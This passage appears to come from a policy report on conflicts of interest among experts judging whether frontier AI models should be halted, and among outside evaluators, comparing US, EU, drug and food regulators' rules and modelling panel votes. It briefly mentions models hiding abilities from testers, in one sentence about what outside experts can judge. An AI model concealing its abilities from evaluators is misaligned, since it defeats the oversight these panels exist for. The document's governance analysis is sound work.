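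Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Sacks had a conflict of interest that would normally be illegal, because he led a firm invested in cryptocurrency while guiding the country's policy on it. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It also reported that his filings did not give the value of his remaining stakes or the dates of his sales, so outsiders could not tell whether his policies had made him richer. Sacks rejected the article as false.

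The count of 449 probably overstates the problem, since by 2025 nearly every software company had some tie to AI, and a stake in a small one may be worth little. The missing values are a more serious fault, because an outsider cannot judge whether an interest is "not so substantial" without knowing its size. Measuring an interest against total wealth also favours the rich. A 2% holding is $10,000 for someone with $500,000 of investments and $20 million for someone with $1 billion, and a person who would ignore $10,000 might not ignore $20 million.

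The same holding would create a sharper conflict for a member of a halt panel than for Sacks, because the panel would rule on one company's model, while he advised on policy for whole industries. A law could require every waiver to state the dollar value of the interest, the decisions it covers and why nobody else was suitable. It could also require the waiver to be published before the vote, when it could still change who takes part.

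### Shares that nobody can easily sell

Selling the shares is the simplest remedy for the researcher's largest conflict, but it can trigger a large tax bill. Suppose her shares in A are worth $13 million and cost her almost nothing. At the top federal rate of 23.8% on such gains, she would owe about $3.1 million if she sold them. Section 1043 of the US tax code lets federal officials defer that tax when ethics rules require a sale. The official must get a certificate of divestiture before selling, then put the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. The official pays the deferred tax when she sells the new investments.

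However, the law excludes special government employees from this relief. A researcher who joined the testing centre full time could defer the $3.1 million in tax, but one who joined a panel for three weeks would owe it immediately. Few people would accept that tax bill for three weeks' work. Congress could extend the deferral to panel members at little cost, because the Treasury would still collect the tax later.

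A blind trust does not immediately remove a conflict of interest. The owner hands her investments to an independent trustee, who may sell them and buy others without telling her what the new ones are. But she knows what she put in, so under federal rules she keeps the conflict until the trustee tells her that the original shares have been disposed of or are worth less than $1,000. The assets must also be free of restrictions on sale unless the ethics office approves, and shares in a private lab usually carry such restrictions. If the trustee can't sell the shares either, she still has the conflict.

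She might find a private buyer, but A may have the right to refuse the sale. A could offer to buy the shares itself, but a generous price would be a gift to someone about to judge its model, and a low price might make her resentful. An independent valuer could instead set the price before her appointment, with A required by law to permit the sale. She should also be paid in cash. If A merely promised to pay her $13 million later, a halt that threatened A's survival would also threaten her payment.

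She could also give the shares away irrevocably, which would remove her financial interest under Section 208 if she had no control over the recipient. If she can do none of this before the panel meets, the remaining options are recusal and a waiver.

Divestment leaves her other ties as they were. Her husband would still work at B and she would still be talking to C.

### The gap in the European rule

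Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the EU's scientific panel from being employed by a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or having a contractual relationship with one that could affect their independence, "throughout the term of office". Members must also declare any interest that might compromise their independence or might reasonably seem to, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and must update the declaration whenever those circumstances change.

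The researcher's departure from A 14 months ago is no obstacle, because the regulation sets no cooling-off period. She would have to declare her old job only if it might reasonably seem to affect her independence, as it surely would here. She would also have to declare her husband's job, the talks with C and the donor's shares. Signing a contract with C during her term would break the rule if the contract could affect her independence, even if the job began afterwards. A mere understanding with C would not break the rule.

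Her shares are the strangest case, since Article 10 does not mention shareholdings. Private shares often come with a contract between the company and the shareholder that restricts sales or lets the company buy the shares back. A strict reader could call that a contractual relationship with a provider. On that reading, $100 of private shares might disqualify her, while $10 million of listed shares bought through a stockbroker would only need declaring, which is surely not what the rule was meant to do.

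Declaring an interest does not by itself exclude a member from a decision. Article 10 allows the AI Office to take measures, including dismissal, when a member fails to meet their obligations, but a member who declares $13 million of shares has met her duty to disclose them. Other provisions partly address this. The European Commission must select experts for their impartiality, and it takes possible conflicts into account when it assigns members to tasks. The panel's secretariat must identify and manage conflicts. However, the regulation does not specify how large an interest must be before a member has to stand aside.

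This matters most for a qualified alert, the panel's formal warning to the AI Office. Members can prepare one on their own initiative, but sending it takes at least a simple majority of the whole panel. The Commission can keep a conflicted member from being the rapporteur, who leads the work on a task, but the articles on conflicts do not expressly stop her from voting on the alert. The panel's rules of procedure could bar her from voting without changing the regulation, since they have to cover both voting and the principle of independence.

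The Commission must publish the declarations, so anyone can read them and complain, whereas American law keeps most temporary experts' disclosure forms confidential. How much publication helps depends on what people do with the disclosures.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest did harm in an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Students guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars closely sent them suggestions. The guessers always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, the advisers also earned more when the guesser was accurate, but in the other two, the advisers earned more when the guesser guessed high. The guessers were told about this incentive in only one of those two groups.

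| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure led the advisers to raise their suggestions by about $4. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough, so their guesses were higher than those of people who had received no warning. They also earned less, while the advisers with the conflict did better under disclosure.

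Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel that fair warning frees her to pursue her own interest. They explored both explanations in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). On a halt panel, a member who had declared her shares in A might similarly feel that it was now up to her colleagues to allow for her bias.

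Disclosure can also put pressure on the people who hear it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have looked like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure weakened when the disclosure came from a third party, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A junior panel member who hears a famous colleague declare her shares may feel similar pressure, so it would be better for the secretariat to circulate the declaration in advance.

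Later work found that disclosure helps under some conditions. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More of them turned it down when they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved. Advisers in the first experiment had no such choice. A requirement to declare interests publicly may therefore help most before a panel meets, by leading candidates to sell shares or end consulting contracts so that they have nothing to report.

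Professional norms and penalties also affect how well disclosure works. Sah (2019) found that disclosure made advisers less biased where the setting reminded them that the client's interests came first. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when clients could punish a biased adviser at some cost to themselves. AI evaluation is a young profession, and an evaluator who falsely clears a model may never be punished because nobody can prove what she believed.

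These experiments involved small sums, and mostly strangers who knew less than their advisers. Members of a halt panel would be experts with weeks to argue, and they could check one another's reading of the test logs. The experiments therefore do not justify concluding that declarations on such a panel do more harm than good. But they are good evidence against relying on colleagues or the public to correct for a member's bias, and nobody knows how to calculate the right correction. A declaration is most useful when it goes to an official who can recuse the member or make her divest.

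### Stricter rules for medicines and food

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs, goes well beyond requiring experts to declare their interests. It does not let experts who own shares in drug companies take part in its assessments. Experts who used to work in the industry generally face restrictions for three years. Former executives can never take part in decisions about the company they worked for, and experts who led a drug's development can never take part in decisions about that drug. Since 2015 the EMA has also restricted experts as soon as they plan to take a job in the industry.

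If the same rules applied to AI, the researcher could not work on A's model for another 22 months, and she could not take part at all until she sold her shares. The ban would be permanent if she had led the training of the model under review, which seems sensible because she would be judging her own work. The talks with C would exclude her once she planned to accept. She would have to declare her husband's job, and the agency could limit her role because of it. No rule specifically addresses donors who own shares.

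The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in food, adopted a two-year cooling-off period in 2017 for past employment and consulting that overlaps with a panel's work. Experts may not hold investments in companies affected by EFSA's work, and private funding may make up no more than 25% of the research budget they manage. Under these rules, the researcher would have to wait ten more months, sell her shares, and declare her husband's job and the talks with C. The limit on research money comes closer than any other rule here to covering the non-profit, but EFSA wrote it for food companies that sponsor laboratories, and it might well not apply to a charity funded by an investor.

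Ties to a developer's competitors need their own rule, as a European case shows. The European Commission refused to let D&A Pharma, a French company, sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal because one of the experts consulted by the European Medicines Agency had led research on a rival product. The court did so without having to find that he had been biased. An AI developer could cite that ruling to challenge a halt if a panel member's husband worked at a competitor.

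Long exclusions would be a bigger problem in AI than in medicine. An expert who left a lab three years ago has never worked with its current models, while a former drug company employee would still understand clinical trials after the same time away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that cooling-off periods also restrict evaluators' careers and could make recruitment harder, and concludes that proportionate disclosure and management of conflicts are likely to be particularly important. That approach is reasonable for testers whose results others can repeat. For experts voting on a halt, the experiments suggest adding a firm ban on owning shares, which would lose far less expertise than a ban on former employees.

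### AEF-1 and its critic

Third-party evaluators have written a voluntary standard for their own work. AEF-1, by Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and colleagues, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard for judging whether a particular evaluation met minimum conditions of access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce, itself an evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the other founding members included METR, RAND and SecureBio, and the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard.

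AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, written to meet that requirement, recuses people from evaluating a developer's systems if they, their spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest in that developer. Under a policy like this, the researcher could not evaluate A. Anthropic likewise wrote in October 2026 that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Joe Bak-Coleman, whose map of evaluators' links to AI companies appeared in November, found what he called loopholes for ties like the researcher's other ones.

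His first objection is to AEF-1's question about jobs. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". He is right about the wording, because an evaluator could truthfully answer no a week after leaving the company, or while holding an offer from it. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal PNAS, which asks its authors about the previous 48 months. The researcher would have to disclose the job she left 14 months ago in a PNAS article, but it would not change her answer to AEF-1's question.

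He also gives real examples. OpenAI lists a researcher who had consulted for it as a contributor to its published safety report on GPT-4o, and that researcher later helped write a Transluce report evaluating the same model. An economist left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his old job.

His third example is less damaging than it looks, because METR disclosed the conflict. One evaluator on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for this is METR's own disclosures in that report. The standard also contains a general requirement that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which plainly covers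 job talks. But the checklist has no question about them, and a less scrupulous evaluator could use that as an excuse not to disclose them. The evaluator also stayed on the assessment after the disclosure, whereas Section 208 would have required a federal official to stand aside.

The second objection is that AEF-1 would let a competitor control the evaluator. Its rule against "organizational or financial control" covers only the company under evaluation, so Anthropic could control an evaluator that judged OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that another clause would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake. His example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He says he does not know whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire.

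The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone some way towards closing this gap. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) asked that organisations with embedded evaluators "not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which covers rivals as well as the company under evaluation. It also ruled out other significant business with those companies and any reward that depends on the findings. But it was only an open letter, and AEF-1's wording is narrower. A minority investment like Anthropic's might not amount to ownership or governance under either document. American heart specialists handle such ties more neatly. Bak-Coleman notes that a member of their guideline panels with a tie to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

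Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family and friends. In his comic example, a founder gives his shares to his sister, sets up an evaluator and then assesses the company, and no specific question on the checklist covers this conflict. The criticism is fair, but Section 208 has the same gap, since it covers a spouse and minor children but not siblings. Only the broader impartiality rule might cover the sister. Transluce's rule on a spouse's financial interests could stop the invented researcher from evaluating B, where her husband works, but his job would not stop her from evaluating A.

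The last two objections concern evaluators' future access to models and their donors' stakes in AI companies. No checklist can remove an evaluator's fear of losing access after a harsh report. Adan and colleagues similarly argue that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access, and so cannot show whether the evaluator could keep that access on its own terms. But a standard could easily require evaluators to name each large donor and any stake the donor is known to hold in a frontier developer.

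Transluce's policy partly addresses this problem. It reports that 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. METR would have refused that money. Transluce is unusually candid in publishing these figures, but they cover only people who worked for a developer when they gave. They would leave out a founder who had retired shortly before donating. They would also leave out an outside investor with a billion dollars in Anthropic, the kind of donor who funds the researcher's salary.

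Ties through donors can also embarrass official bodies. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that a supposedly independent UN panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Most conflict rules cover payments from the company to the expert, but not cases where a wealthy person owns part of the company and separately pays the expert.

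AEF-1 does not appear to have responded publicly to Bak-Coleman's objections by 5 December, two days after he published them. Adding three questions to the checklist could address most of his complaints: whether anyone has worked or consulted for a frontier developer in the past four years, whether anyone is discussing a job with one, and which large donors own shares in one.

The table shows how each set of rules would apply to the researcher in a decision on A's model. It treats AI developers as the EMA treats drug companies and EFSA treats food companies. Under AEF-1, "general duty" means she should disclose the tie as a potential conflict even though no specific question covers it.

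| Tie | US federal law | EU AI panel | EMA | EFSA | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left A 14 months ago | Not caught; the limit is one year | Must declare | Barred for three years | Barred for two years | General duty |
| Private shares in A | Barred without a waiver | Must declare; possibly barred if they come with a contract | Barred | Barred | Must disclose; recused under Transluce's policy |
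| Husband works at B | Barred if the finding would predictably affect his shares or pay | Must declare | Must declare; role may be limited | Must declare | General duty |
| Job talks with C | Barred if the finding would predictably affect C | Must declare; barred if she signs a contract that could affect her independence | Barred once she plans to take the job | Must declare | General duty |
| Non-profit's donor owns shares in A | Not caught, except perhaps by the impartiality rule | Must declare if it might seem to affect her | Not caught | Probably not caught | No specific question; general duty at most |

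## Whether to exclude linked experts, and what exclusion does to a verdict

If the law bars the researcher from voting on company A's model, her $13 million of shares can no longer affect the result. But the panel also loses someone who knows how A trains its models and where a tester might have gone wrong. The choice depends on which would do more harm, her financial interest or the loss of her knowledge. It also depends on how the panel counts an empty seat, which gets much less attention.

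People who want to exclude industry-linked members have to show that ties change votes. The FDA's voting records only partly support this, mainly for members whose ties are exclusively to the drug's sponsor. Advocates of exclusion also have to show that colleagues cannot correct for the bias, and the experiments on disclosure are fairly good evidence of that. They also need enough people without ties who could do the work about as well. Some add that a decision to halt must survive in court, which the European Commission's refusal of Hopveus did not. That argument is the hardest to answer, because it holds even if no tie ever changed a vote.

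The case against exclusion starts from what *Conflicted scientists* (McComas et al., 2005) calls the "shared pool" dilemma, in which the government and industry want the same scientists. FDA staff and former committee members whom GAO interviewed for a 2008 report generally agreed that they do. If companies hire the best people, banning everyone they have hired makes the panel less skilled. But that is a reason to keep linked experts only if the lost skill bears on the question and losing it does more harm than the bias. A former lab employee's experience matters a great deal for deciding whether testers drew out everything a model could do, but much less for deciding what the legislature meant by "automate".

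### Whether unlinked experts of equal skill exist

The FDA paid the consulting firm Eastern Research Group to compare the expertise of advisory committee members with and without waivers, which let members serve despite financial conflicts of interest. The resulting study, *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), scored 124 standing members from 0 to 1 on their experience, publications and citations. The 32 members with waivers averaged 0.40 and the other 92 averaged 0.31, a gap equivalent to 260 more publications or nearly 14 more years of experience. But among members with waivers, those with larger financial interests did not score higher, so the FDA gained no extra expertise by tolerating larger conflicts.

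The same team looked for people who could replace 17 members with waivers. In 88 hours they found 70 candidates with an average score of 0.54. Thirty of these had stated in published articles that they had no conflicts, enough to replace the 17 members in every field except pharmacology. Ackerley and colleagues still called the prospect of a conflict-free panel "speculative". They had not asked any of the candidates whether they would serve, and published statements are unreliable, since three of the 17 members had also stated in print that they had no conflicts.

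Their figures allow a more hopeful reading. The search of published articles found direct or indirect ties for 13 of the 17 members known to have them. If it was equally good at finding the candidates' ties, eight or nine of the 30 had conflicts after all, and more than 20 did not. If a third of those without conflicts refused to serve, about 14 would remain for 17 places. The search took one person little more than two weeks, and a longer one would probably have found the few more people needed.

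Several public interest groups reanalysed the data and told the FDA that it could easily find qualified experts without conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). The word "easily" is too strong, because nobody had telephoned the candidates. The groups wanted the FDA to adopt its own draft rule, described in Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007). The rule would have barred anyone with more than $50,000 a year in industry ties and let people with smaller ties take part without a vote. The median interest among members with waivers was $14,500, so at least half of them would probably have kept their seats and lost only their votes.

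Congress chose instead to cap the number of waivers, starting in October 2007. Over the following year, vacancies on the FDA's committees rose from 168 to 210, according to FDA's *Annual Report on the Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Vacancies* (2009). The cancer drugs committee received 108 nominations, but only four nominees were both qualified and willing to serve under the rules. Strict conflict rules may have caused that shortage, but they cannot explain why the veterinary committee filled none of its 11 vacancies when it had 105 qualified and willing nominees.

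Later vacancies are just as hard to blame on the rules. Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* reports vacancy rates as high as 24% in fiscal 2012, the year Congress removed the cap. The rate fell to 14% by the end of fiscal 2013, according to Pink Sheet's *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve*, but had risen to 28% in 2024, with no cap in force. FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024’s Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures* shows that the agency contacted 762 people about meetings that year. Of these, 49 did not take part because of potential conflicts, and 264 did not for other reasons. The FDA also received 300 nominations for a new digital health committee that year and filled all nine seats.

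The European Commission filled its AI panel without current employees of AI providers, but that does not show the panel's members can test a frontier model as well as lab staff can. A government could repeat the 2007 search for AI experts, but it would need a different measure of skill, because publication counts are a poor measure for people whose employers keep their best work secret.

### Nine votes on a dangerous model

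Suppose nine experts vote on a model that really has crossed the legal line. Each unbiased expert sees this with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and five votes make a halt finding. The probability that exactly k of them vote yes is

C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k),

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from nine. Adding the results for k = 5 to k = 9 gives 90%.

To calculate false alarms, suppose also that each unbiased expert has a 0.3 probability of wrongly voting yes on a model below the line. The table compares several ways of treating three industry-linked members.

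| Panel | Finds a model over the line | Halts a model below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Nine unbiased members, five votes needed | 90% | 10% |
| Three linked members always vote no | 42% | 1% |
| Those three recused, four votes of six needed | 74% | 7% |
| Those three recused, three votes of six enough | 93% | 26% |
| Those three replaced by outsiders who are right 60% of the time | 86% | 14% |
| Three linked members kept, each 10 points less likely to vote yes | 86% | 6% |

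Three fixed votes against a halt more than halve the chance of a correct halt, because five of the other six members then have to vote for one. Recusal recovers much of the loss. Ties cause most of the remaining loss, since six people split three to three about 19% of the time. If a tie means no halt, the panel misses more dangerous models, and if a tie means a halt, it stops many more harmless ones.

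Replacing the three with outsiders seems to work much better than recusing them, mostly because it fills the seats. Even three people voting by coin toss would raise the share of dangerous models the panel finds from 74% to 80%, though they would also raise the share of harmless ones it halts from 7% to 20%. A fairer comparison is with a panel of six that settles ties by coin toss, which finds 84% of dangerous models and halts 16% of harmless ones. The outsiders improve on each figure by only about two points.

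The last row favours keeping linked experts. If they lean towards "no" by only 10 points, about as much as the FDA members tied to a sponsor leaned towards approval, a panel that keeps them finds more dangerous models and halts fewer harmless ones than a panel of six that needs four votes. Recusal under the four-vote rule finds more dangerous models only if the lean exceeds about 30 points. If a coin toss settles ties, the break-even point falls to about 14 points, although recusal still causes more false alarms.

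A lean of 14 points is plausible for someone with millions of dollars in unsold shares, but less so for someone who left a lab three years ago and sold all their shares. The arithmetic therefore supports excluding shareholders more than excluding former employees.

All these figures assume that members make their mistakes independently. But members would read the same test report, so they would often be wrong together. Suppose that for one dangerous model in five, the testers fail to elicit the dangerous ability and every member votes no. If each member is right about 87.5% of the remaining dangerous models, she still identifies 70% of all dangerous models. A panel of nine then finds 80% of them instead of 90%, and a panel of 900 could do no better. Recusing three members, with four of six votes needed, lowers the figure only to 78%. Adding a second team of testers would help more than changing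 the panel's members.

Shared mistakes can also cause false alarms, for example when a harmless model scores well because the test answers leaked into its training data. The European rules make shared mistakes more likely. When the Commission obtains documents from a developer at the panel's request, only the member leading the task and up to two contributors may see them. The other 57 members would have to vote largely on what those three told them.

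### When an empty seat counts as a no

Article 18 of the European Commission's regulation allows the EU panel to send a qualified alert only after "a decision by at least a simple majority of the members". Recital 10 uses nearly the same words, and neither text reduces the number of votes needed when members stand aside. With 60 members, an alert needs 31 votes, so a recusal has the same effect as a no vote.

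In the nine-member example, this rule would leave the panel needing five votes from six people. Its chance of finding a dangerous model would be 42%, the same as if the three linked members had stayed and voted no. On the EU panel, if 12 members stood aside, 31 of the other 48 (about 65%) would have to agree. If each member independently had a 0.7 probability of being right, the chance of an alert would be about 84%, whereas with all 60 voting it would be nearly certain.

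A developer therefore loses nothing when panel members who favor it are recused, and it gains when any other member is recused. It could create a conflict for a member it expected to vote yes, perhaps by offering her husband a job. The same problem affects requests for information, which need support from one-third of the members, or 20 people.

The bar is high because an alert can have serious consequences for a company, and requiring a majority of all members stops a small group from sending one while the others are away. A quorum would also prevent that, so the rule could instead require a majority of the members who are free to vote, as long as at least 40 take part. This change would probably require amending the regulation, because the panel's own procedures can add detail but presumably cannot override Article 18.

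The Commission also keeps a reserve list of qualified experts who did not get a seat. It uses the list to replace members it has dismissed, but the regulation does not provide for a stand-in when a member is recused from one decision. A halt law could provide for stand-ins, which would keep the number of voters constant and avoid most ties.

### Opinions, campaigns and movements

An expert who owns no shares may still have decided before hearing the evidence. One professor has signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and another has written that a pause would hand the lead to China. Neither would gain money from the vote. Ackerley and colleagues left such "intellectual conflicts" out of their study because these are hard to measure.

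An expert's view about the dangers of AI becomes a conflict of interest only when she would lose something by changing her mind, as she might if she worked for a group that campaigns for a pause. The view alone is not a conflict, because forming such views is part of her job. An economist at a think tank that campaigns against AI regulation has the same problem in reverse. Their jobs should count as interests even if the letter and the article do not.

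Members should also be able to separate the finding from the policy. A member who thinks halts are foolish can still report honestly that a model has crossed the threshold, but one who announced, before seeing the evidence, that this model had crossed it should stand aside. American drug law once had a similar rule, which allowed no waiver when a member's own scientific work was under discussion. By that standard, the person who designed the main test could explain it to the panel but should not vote on whether it was good enough.

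Experts who have already made up their minds can do as much damage as experts with financial ties. If three of the nine members always vote for a halt, the panel halts 99% of dangerous models but also 58% of harmless ones.

Effective altruism is a harder case, because it combines shared opinions with jobs, friendships and grants, as Bak-Coleman's map of AI evaluators illustrated. The panel can list each job, friendship and grant and judge it by the usual rules. Banning anyone who belongs to the movement would be a mistake, because the movement has no agreed membership, people would stop admitting they belong, and the panel would need a similar ban for those who want AI development to go faster.

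A close-knit group can weaken a panel even if nobody in it is biased. Suppose three of the nine members always reach the same view because they talk to the same people, and that view is right 70% of the time. The panel's chance of identifying a dangerous model falls from 90% to 82%, and its false alarm rate rises from 10% to 18%. Three members who think alike add little more to the panel's judgment than one would, so limiting how many come from the same network would help more than a ban. The EU limits how many members can come from one country, but not how many can come from one university or research network.

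The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires US government advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", and the FDA's committees include consumer and patient representatives. A government could balance a nine-member halt panel by seating two members committed to a pause and two committed against it. Their votes would cancel out, and the other five would decide. The panel would do no better than a panel of five, at 84% and 16%, though the five would hear both sets of arguments. Nine members who were all willing to change their minds would do better, if a government could find them.

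### Replacing a whole panel

A government can also cite conflicts of interest to remove experts it dislikes. On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends how doctors should use vaccines. Kennedy (2025) said in *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines* that the purpose was to avoid conflicts of interest. CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* points out that the department's statement did not describe any conflict among the sitting members.

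The department's second reason was that all 17 members had joined under President Biden, 13 of them in the previous year, so the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. BioWorld's *US HHS guts vaccine advisory committee* quotes the department's complaint that the old administration had tried to "lock in public health ideology". A government that fills most of a panel shortly before leaving office gives its successor a grievance, but that grievance is about who appointed the members. It would apply equally if none of them had ever taken money from a vaccine company.

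Kennedy had claimed that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, trace that figure to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. In the committee's own disclosure records, the share of members reporting a conflict at an average meeting fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024, or less than one person per meeting. Most of the recent conflicts were research support, and less than 1% of members reported consulting fees or shares.

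Disclosure records omit ties that members failed to declare, and Science found some among the FDA's advisers. But the figures also include past ties that the government may not have counted as conflicts. Lurie has spent years criticising industry influence on the FDA and had no obvious reason to play the problem down. Kennedy also claimed that members had left gaps in their conflict forms. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* explains that this misrepresents a 2009 audit, which covered the forms of every advisory body at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An incomplete form is a fault, but it does not show that the person has a conflict.

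Kennedy appointed the first new members two days after the dismissals. The new committee changed the official advice on flu, COVID and hepatitis B vaccines. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked the appointments while a lawsuit continued. The judge's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026) found that the government had skipped the "rigorous screening" it had used for decades and had probably broken the law. The court concluded that the new committee was not fairly balanced (Georgetown CCF, *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*, 2026). The judge wrote that of its 15 members, "only six appear to have any meaningful experience in vaccines" (quoted in California Insider, *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel*).

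The government appealed, and its lawyer told the appeals court in October that the order was keeping the committee from meeting at all (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). One appeals judge said he could not tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*, so the government may still win.

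A halt panel would be more vulnerable to this tactic, because its members would have more ties than the vaccine advisers did and an accuser could name real ones. If training may continue until the panel objects, a president who wanted to protect a developer could do it equally well with a friendlier panel or with a long court case that left no panel able to meet.

A law could make such a purge harder by requiring a separate finding against each member, made by someone other than the official who appoints the panel. It could also stagger the terms so that no government appoints nearly all the members at once. The European reserve list is another safeguard, since the Commission normally has to replace a dismissed expert with someone it has already vetted. But the Commission itself drew up that list, and a new government in Washington would want to write its own.

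The FDA's policy change in April 2025 was much milder. Citing low public trust, its commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees wherever the law allowed. GAO explains that these representatives do not vote and are not subject to the conflict-of-interest rules, so the policy took away no votes. Companies still present their own drugs to the committees. The policy removed people whose loyalties everyone already knew, and did not address the harder problem of voting members with unnoticed ties.

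Tighter rules for one kind of panel can also lead an agency to use another kind. The FDA has begun holding separate "expert panels", which its officials say the advisory committee law does not cover. A halt law would need to specify which body makes the finding, or a government could ask a different one.

### Ways to use linked experts without their votes

The FDA has sometimes granted limited waivers that let a member join the discussion but not vote. This keeps her knowledge available, but she can still influence the votes of others. Suppose three linked experts advise the six unlinked members of the halt panel. If their advice raises each voter's chance of being right from 70% to 75%, the panel finds 83% of dangerous models instead of 74%. If their advice lowers that chance to 60%, the panel finds only 54%. It would be safer to put written questions to the linked experts, publish or record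 their answers, and have them leave before the panel deliberates.

Drawing voters by lot from a larger pool would prevent both the government and the developer from choosing who judges a particular model. It would also make bribery and flattery harder, because the developer would have to court everyone in the pool. But a random draw does not remove conflicts. If 20 experts in a pool of 60 had industry ties, a panel of nine would include three of them on average, and they would hold a majority on about one panel in eight. The law could prevent such majorities by requiring that most seats be filled by lot from experts without ties.

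The EU allows up to a fifth of its panel to come from outside the European Economic Area. In AI, using foreign experts does less to avoid conflicts of interest than one might expect, because an engineer in Toronto or Seoul can also own shares in an American lab or hope to work there. Her government may also have its own reasons to want that lab stopped.

People from neighbouring fields are more promising. A statistician or a specialist in clinical trials can judge whether a test was well designed without having worked on AI. They are least able to judge whether a model was hiding an ability or whether the testers had given it poor tools. A panel could reserve some seats for them and let them order another test, which would also guard against the shared mistakes that voting cannot correct.

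Published dissents would show outsiders why members disagreed. If six members say yes and three say no, it matters whether the three doubted the test results or read the law differently, and whether all three had ties to the developer. The EU regulation requires the panel to publish its opinions, with exceptions for secrets, but does not mention dissents or vote counts, so an opinion backed by 31 members could look the same as one backed by 60. But a future employer can read a signed dissent too. A panel could publish the reasons without names and give the names to an auditor, who could compare them with members' later jobs.

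## Who chooses and pays outside evaluators, and who controls their access

A halt panel would spend most of its time reading other people's test results, so the testers' incentives matter at least as much as the panel's.

Suppose an evaluator will earn $3 million from a developer over the next few years if it keeps the work. It has a 90% chance of keeping the work if its report is reassuring and a 40% chance if its report is alarming. An alarming report then costs the evaluator $1.5 million on average, even if the developer never makes a threat.

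The developer can apply this pressure by choosing the evaluator, by paying it, or by controlling its access to models, staff and records. Removing only one of these powers may achieve little. If a public fund pays the fee but the developer still chooses the evaluator, the alarming report still costs the evaluator 1.5 million. If a regulator draws the evaluator by lot from five candidates, each has a 20% chance of the next job whatever it reported, so the evaluator no longer loses that money, even if the developer pays the fee. METR takes no fees from developers but still depends on them for access, and donors might lose interest if it had nothing to evaluate.

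Choosing the evaluator can distort the result even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of missing it, independently of the others. A developer that hires one at random has a 30% chance of getting a false all-clear. If it can hire all three and publish only the most favourable report, the chance rises to 66%, because only one of them has to miss the ability.

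### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence about these arrangements comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution regulator required many plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on about half of 473 plants, selected at random.

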